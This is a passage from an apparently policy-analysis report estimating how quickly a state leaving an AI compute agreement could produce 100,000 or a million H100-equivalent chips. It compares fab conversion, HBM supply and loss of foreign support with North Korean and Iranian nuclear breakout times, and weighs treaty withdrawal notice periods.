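Breakout times for uranium are easier to compare in separative work units, because a partly enriched stock saves work without being bomb material. A significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. On Henderson's figures, producing that takes about 4,700 units from natural uranium, 1,750 from uranium at 3.67 per cent, and 500 from uranium just under 20 per cent. An illustrative plant with a capacity of 6,000 units a year would need nine and a half months, three and a half months or one month respectively, provided it had enough of the starting material. The four days Iran took to start enrichment at Fordow would add little to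 these times.

### The chip sum

A fab has more steps to get through before its first output:

breakout time = switching + cycle time + packaging + installation + quantity ÷ rate

The rate is the lowest of three: how fast the state can make processors, HBM and finished packages.

The example fab starts 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC plans to reach the same rate at its Arizona plant, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price* reports a rumour that the plant was running at about 10,000 a month, with equipment for another 14,000 on the way. The example fab is small by TSMC's standards. Even 50,000 wafers a month is half the capacity of one of the company's largest plants, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*.

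Suppose the fab makes H100s, so that each working chip counts as exactly one H100e. The H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres, according to Cerebras, an American company that sells a rival chip the size of a whole wafer. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smart-card chips, gives a formula for the number of dies on a round wafer. Leaving out any dies set aside for testing, it is:

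dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Cerebras and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) both give 72. The formula is an approximation, so 63 may be slightly low.

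The same smart-card paper estimates yield in a way that allows for defects to cluster:

yield = (1 + D × A ÷ a)^(−a)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre, and a smaller value of a means more clustering. Cerebras cites a reported figure of about 0.001 defects per square millimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process. With an illustrative a of 2, the yield is 50 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under the simpler exponential model. The real yield could be much higher, because an H100-like die has 144 cores and the manufacturer can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the die.

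| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 20,000 a month | Planned capacity of TSMC's Arizona plant |
| Dies per wafer | 63 | Formula for an 814 mm² die |
| Yield | 50 per cent | Illustrative, close to both yield models |
| Switching | 10 days | Illustrative, the time to get the first masks for a finished design |
| Cycle time | 104 days | Illustrative, the middle of the 80 to 128 days for a 7 nm wafer |
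| Packaging | 56 days | Epoch AI's estimate of eight weeks |
| Servers and installation | 40 days | Illustrative, with the building already waiting |
| Packaging losses | None | Illustrative |

The four waiting steps add up to 210 days, or about seven months. The fab then makes 20,000 × 63 × 0.5 = 630,000 processors a month. If HBM and packaging are ample, making 100,000 H100e takes another 5 days and making a million takes another 48. The totals are about 7 months and 8.5 months, so a target ten times as large adds only six weeks.

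A rate of 630,000 processors a month is very high for one small fab. It comes to more than 7.5 million a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, and also considers a higher figure of about a million a quarter for 2024. The arithmetic may still be right, since AI chips used only a small part of the world's advanced logic in 2025, but the comparison shows that "ample HBM and packaging" is a very generous assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield, so packaging might set the rate for a state without access to TSMC.

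### With limited memory

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. At full output, the example fab would need about 50 million gigabytes a month, or 3.15 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. CXMT's expected HBM output for all of 2026 would supply the fab for less than three weeks.

Suppose the state has only as much HBM as China is likely to produce in 2026, enough for about 10,000 H100e a month in Huawei's chips. The formula then gives 17 months for 100,000 H100e and almost nine years for a million.

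Those totals assume that memory starts to arrive only when the first processors are ready. If the HBM lines were already running when the state withdrew, the state could store memory while it waited for processors. Memory for 100,000 chips would be ready after ten months, and packaging and installation would take about three more. The total would fall to 13 months for 100,000 H100e, but a million would still take more than eight and a half years.

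Saving a few weeks on masks would not bring either date forward.

The HBM limit is itself sensitive to several choices:

- The design of the chip matters a lot. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT will have 96 gigabytes of HBM in 2026 for about half an H100's computing power. An H100 gets twice as much computing power out of less memory. If the same Chinese HBM went into H100s, and if it fitted, it would be enough for about 24,000 a month.
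- The date matters too. At the output that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028, about a million H100e a year, the first 100,000 would no longer have to wait for memory, and a million would take about 15 months. In its optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year, so the example fab would run short of processors before it ran short of memory.
- A stockpile could remove the limit for a while. The 13 million foreign stacks that China had collected by the end of 2024 would equip 2.6 million H100s by capacity, enough for four months at the example fab's full rate. But most of the stacks that Samsung supplied were an older type, which Epoch AI notes would not suit the 950DT. A stockpile is useful only if it matches the chip.

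### Losing the toolmakers

If foreign engineers leave, the fab's output will probably fall gradually. A simple way to represent this is exponential decay:

output at time t = r × e^(−t ÷ τ)

Here r is the rate on the day service stops, and τ (tau) is the time the output takes to fall to about 37 per cent of r. Adding up the output from that day until a later time T gives:

total output = r × τ × (1 − e^(−T ÷ τ))

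The part in brackets is always less than 1, so a fab cut off from its toolmakers can never make more than r × τ, however long it runs. That is the amount it would have made in a time τ at its original rate. A fab that keeps its toolmakers has no such limit.

Part of that burst is useless for AI because, in the example, the first AI wafers come out 114 days after the withdrawal, and the machines deteriorate throughout that time. The number of AI chips the fab can still make is r × τ × e^(−114 ÷ τ), with τ in days. The table assumes that service ends on the day of withdrawal, that the fab would otherwise make 630,000 processors a month, and that HBM is ample. All four values of τ are illustrative.

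| τ | Most AI processors the fab could ever make | Time to 100,000 H100e | Time to 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15,000 | Never | Never |
| 3 months | 540,000 | 7.5 months | Never |
| 6 months | 2 million | 7 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 5.5 million | 7 months | 9.5 months |

CNAS expects a service ban to degrade China's scanners significantly within a year, which could be read as a τ of 12 months. That would limit the burst to 5.5 million H100e, but that is still more than twice China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. τ would have to be less than about four months to keep the state from ever reaching a million H100e, and less than about seven weeks to keep it from reaching 100,000. Worn scanners are unlikely to lose output that quickly, but a fab that runs out of an essential gas or photoresist might.

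With a month's supply of such a material, the example fab could make at most 630,000 processors, enough for 100,000 H100e but not for a million.

The exponential curve is an assumption that real machines may not follow. If engineers learned to keep a tenth of the scanners running indefinitely with parts from the rest, the rate of output would level off and the ceiling on total output would disappear. Several scanners could also fail together, which would be worse for the state than the curve implies.

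Memory makers also need foreign machines. If their output also decays with a τ of 12 months, starting from enough memory for 10,000 H100e a month, they could supply at most 120,000 H100e in total. Even if the state stored every stack from the first day, it would need about two years to get 100,000 H100e running and would never reach a million.

### Four fabs and the nuclear cases

The four cases below use the same fab and differ in what the state has to do first.

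A running fab on the same process needs only new masks. A running fab on another process also needs new tools and a recipe. The table uses an illustrative 410 days for this, the time Texas Instruments took to start production at Lehi. That is probably too short for a state making a process work for the first time, since SMIC needed about three and a half years to get from early work to a phone on sale. The table also assumes that the new process reaches the same 50 per cent yield straight away, which is unlikely.

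The idled fab is one closed under an agreement like the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe. Its restart takes 2 to 14 weeks. The lower figure is what NXP plans for after a brief stop, and the upper is how long the restart at Naka took after the fire. Both are illustrative for a fab that has been idle for years, because no such restart is on record. In the rows with limited memory, the moratorium has also closed the HBM lines. We assume, again for illustration, that these lines need six months to return to stable yields and another six to make the first stacks.

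The fourth fab keeps running but loses foreign support on the day of withdrawal, with a τ of 12 months.

"Smaller target" means one significant quantity or 100,000 H100e, and "larger target" means ten times as much. "Limited HBM" means enough memory for 10,000 H100e a month, and assumes the state stores HBM stacks from the first day they are available.

| Case | Restart or switching | Smaller target | Larger target |
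|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, with stored fuel | 5 weeks | Just under 3 months | About 9 years |
| North Korea, reactor alone | 7 to 11 weeks | 18 months, plus cooling and reprocessing | 13.5 years, plus the same |
| Iran within the limits of the 2015 deal | 1 to 4 days | About 12 months, by the usual estimate | No estimate |
| Illustrative enrichment plant with uranium just under 20 per cent | 4 days, as at Fordow | 5 weeks | 10 months, if the stock is large enough |
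| Running fab, same process, ample HBM | 10 days | 7 months | 8.5 months |
| The same, limited HBM | 10 days | 13 months | 8.6 years |
| Running fab, another process, ample HBM | 13.5 months | 20 months | 21.5 months |
| The same, limited HBM | 13.5 months | 20 months | 8.6 years |
| Idled fab, ample HBM | 2 to 14 weeks | 7 to 10 months | 8.5 to 11.5 months |
| The same, limited HBM from closed lines | 12 months for the HBM lines | 25 months | 9.6 years |
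| Running fab without foreign support, ample HBM | 10 days | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| The same, limited HBM | 10 days | 25 months | Never |

For the smaller target, none of the fabs is as fast as North Korea was with its stored fuel. Packaging and installation alone take 96 days in the example, so even a state with a stockpile of processor dies and HBM would be slightly slower. A running fab on the right process is about a year faster than the North Korean reactor if it has enough memory, and about five months faster with only 10,000 H100e of memory a month.

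The order changes for the larger target. A fab with ample HBM could reach that target in under a year, whereas North Korea would have needed about nine years, even with its old fuel. The only nuclear case in the table that could reach it about as quickly is an enrichment plant with a large stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

With ample HBM and a two-week restart, the idled fab is four days behind the running one, because its operator can order masks while staff restart the machines. If the HBM lines are closed, the idled fab is a year behind.

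### Which inputs change the ranking

Yield and fab size have little effect on the smaller target of 100,000 H100e. Halving the yield to 25 per cent adds five days to that target and about seven weeks to the target of a million. A fab as large as TSMC's biggest would make a million processors in under ten days instead of 48, but its first chips would not arrive any sooner. Using 72 dies per wafer instead of 63 saves less than a week even on the larger target.

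Cycle time matters more, but not enough to change the order by itself. A running fab reaches the smaller target in a little over six months with an 80-day cycle, and in just under eight months with a 128-day cycle.

The choice of process changes whether the fab or the reactor is faster. A fab that has to move to another process takes longer than the North Korean reactor's 18 months, although that figure excludes cooling and reprocessing, which would narrow the gap. With SMIC's three and a half years, the fab would be clearly slower.

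A shortage of HBM can also make a fab slower than the reactor. If the HBM supply fell from 10,000 H100e a month to below about 7,000, the smaller target would take more than 18 months. With a supply close to China's in 2026, the larger target would take many years, whatever the state of the fab.

The order also depends on the endpoint used for each breakout time. If the nuclear endpoint were a finished weapon, the extra year or so would bring the time for North Korea's stored fuel to about 15 months, twice as long as for a running fab with ample HBM. If the chip endpoint were finished wafers, the fab would need about four months, still a little longer than North Korea took to get its plutonium.

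In all the chip rows, the state starts with no usable AI chips. A state that could seize 100,000 H100e already installed in its data centres would reach the smaller target within weeks and come first in the table.

### How much warning a notice period gives

An agreement could also add to the warning time by requiring a state to give notice before it withdraws. In the two most specific proposals, Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice and Finke asks for 4 months, but neither bases the figure on how long a fab takes to convert.

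Scher and colleagues chose a one-year notice period for withdrawal to give inspectors time to make sure the departing state could not build dangerous AI. They worry that if one country leaves to race for superintelligence, others may follow, so they want leaving to be difficult. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

Finke starts from the opposite problem, that a member might need to withdraw before an outsider with enough chips finishes building a data centre to house them. He therefore proposes four months, which is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. He says the figure assumes that members can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would not include a right of withdrawal.

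If a state gives notice, keeps to the rules until the notice period ends and only then starts its wafers, the other governments get the notice period plus the breakout time. That total is 19 months under the MIRI draft and 11 under Finke's proposal for 100,000 H100e from a running fab with ample HBM.

A state that started making AI wafers on the day it gave notice would give much less warning. With ample HBM, it could have a million H100e running after eight and a half months, before the MIRI draft would allow it to leave. Under a four-month notice period, it would finish its first wafers about a week before the exit date. Inspectors would presumably see the wafers, but other governments would still have to act on the inspectors' report.

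A longer notice period gives other states more time, but it could also help a departing state that needs to change to another process. If that state could legally install tools and work on the recipe during a 12-month notice period, it would need only about 8 more months after leaving to reach the smaller target, instead of 20. With 4 months' notice, it would need about 16. If it obeyed the MIRI draft's clause on giving up its chipmaking equipment, it would have no working fab to convert, so none of the four fab cases would apply.

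Under Finke's proposal, a member that had to make its chips after leaving would have them running about seven months after the outsider's data centre was ready. His notice period therefore works best in an agreement that leaves members with a large stock of chips. Members could also break out fastest from such an agreement.

Neither period would help much against a state that gave a single day's notice, as North Korea did in 2002.
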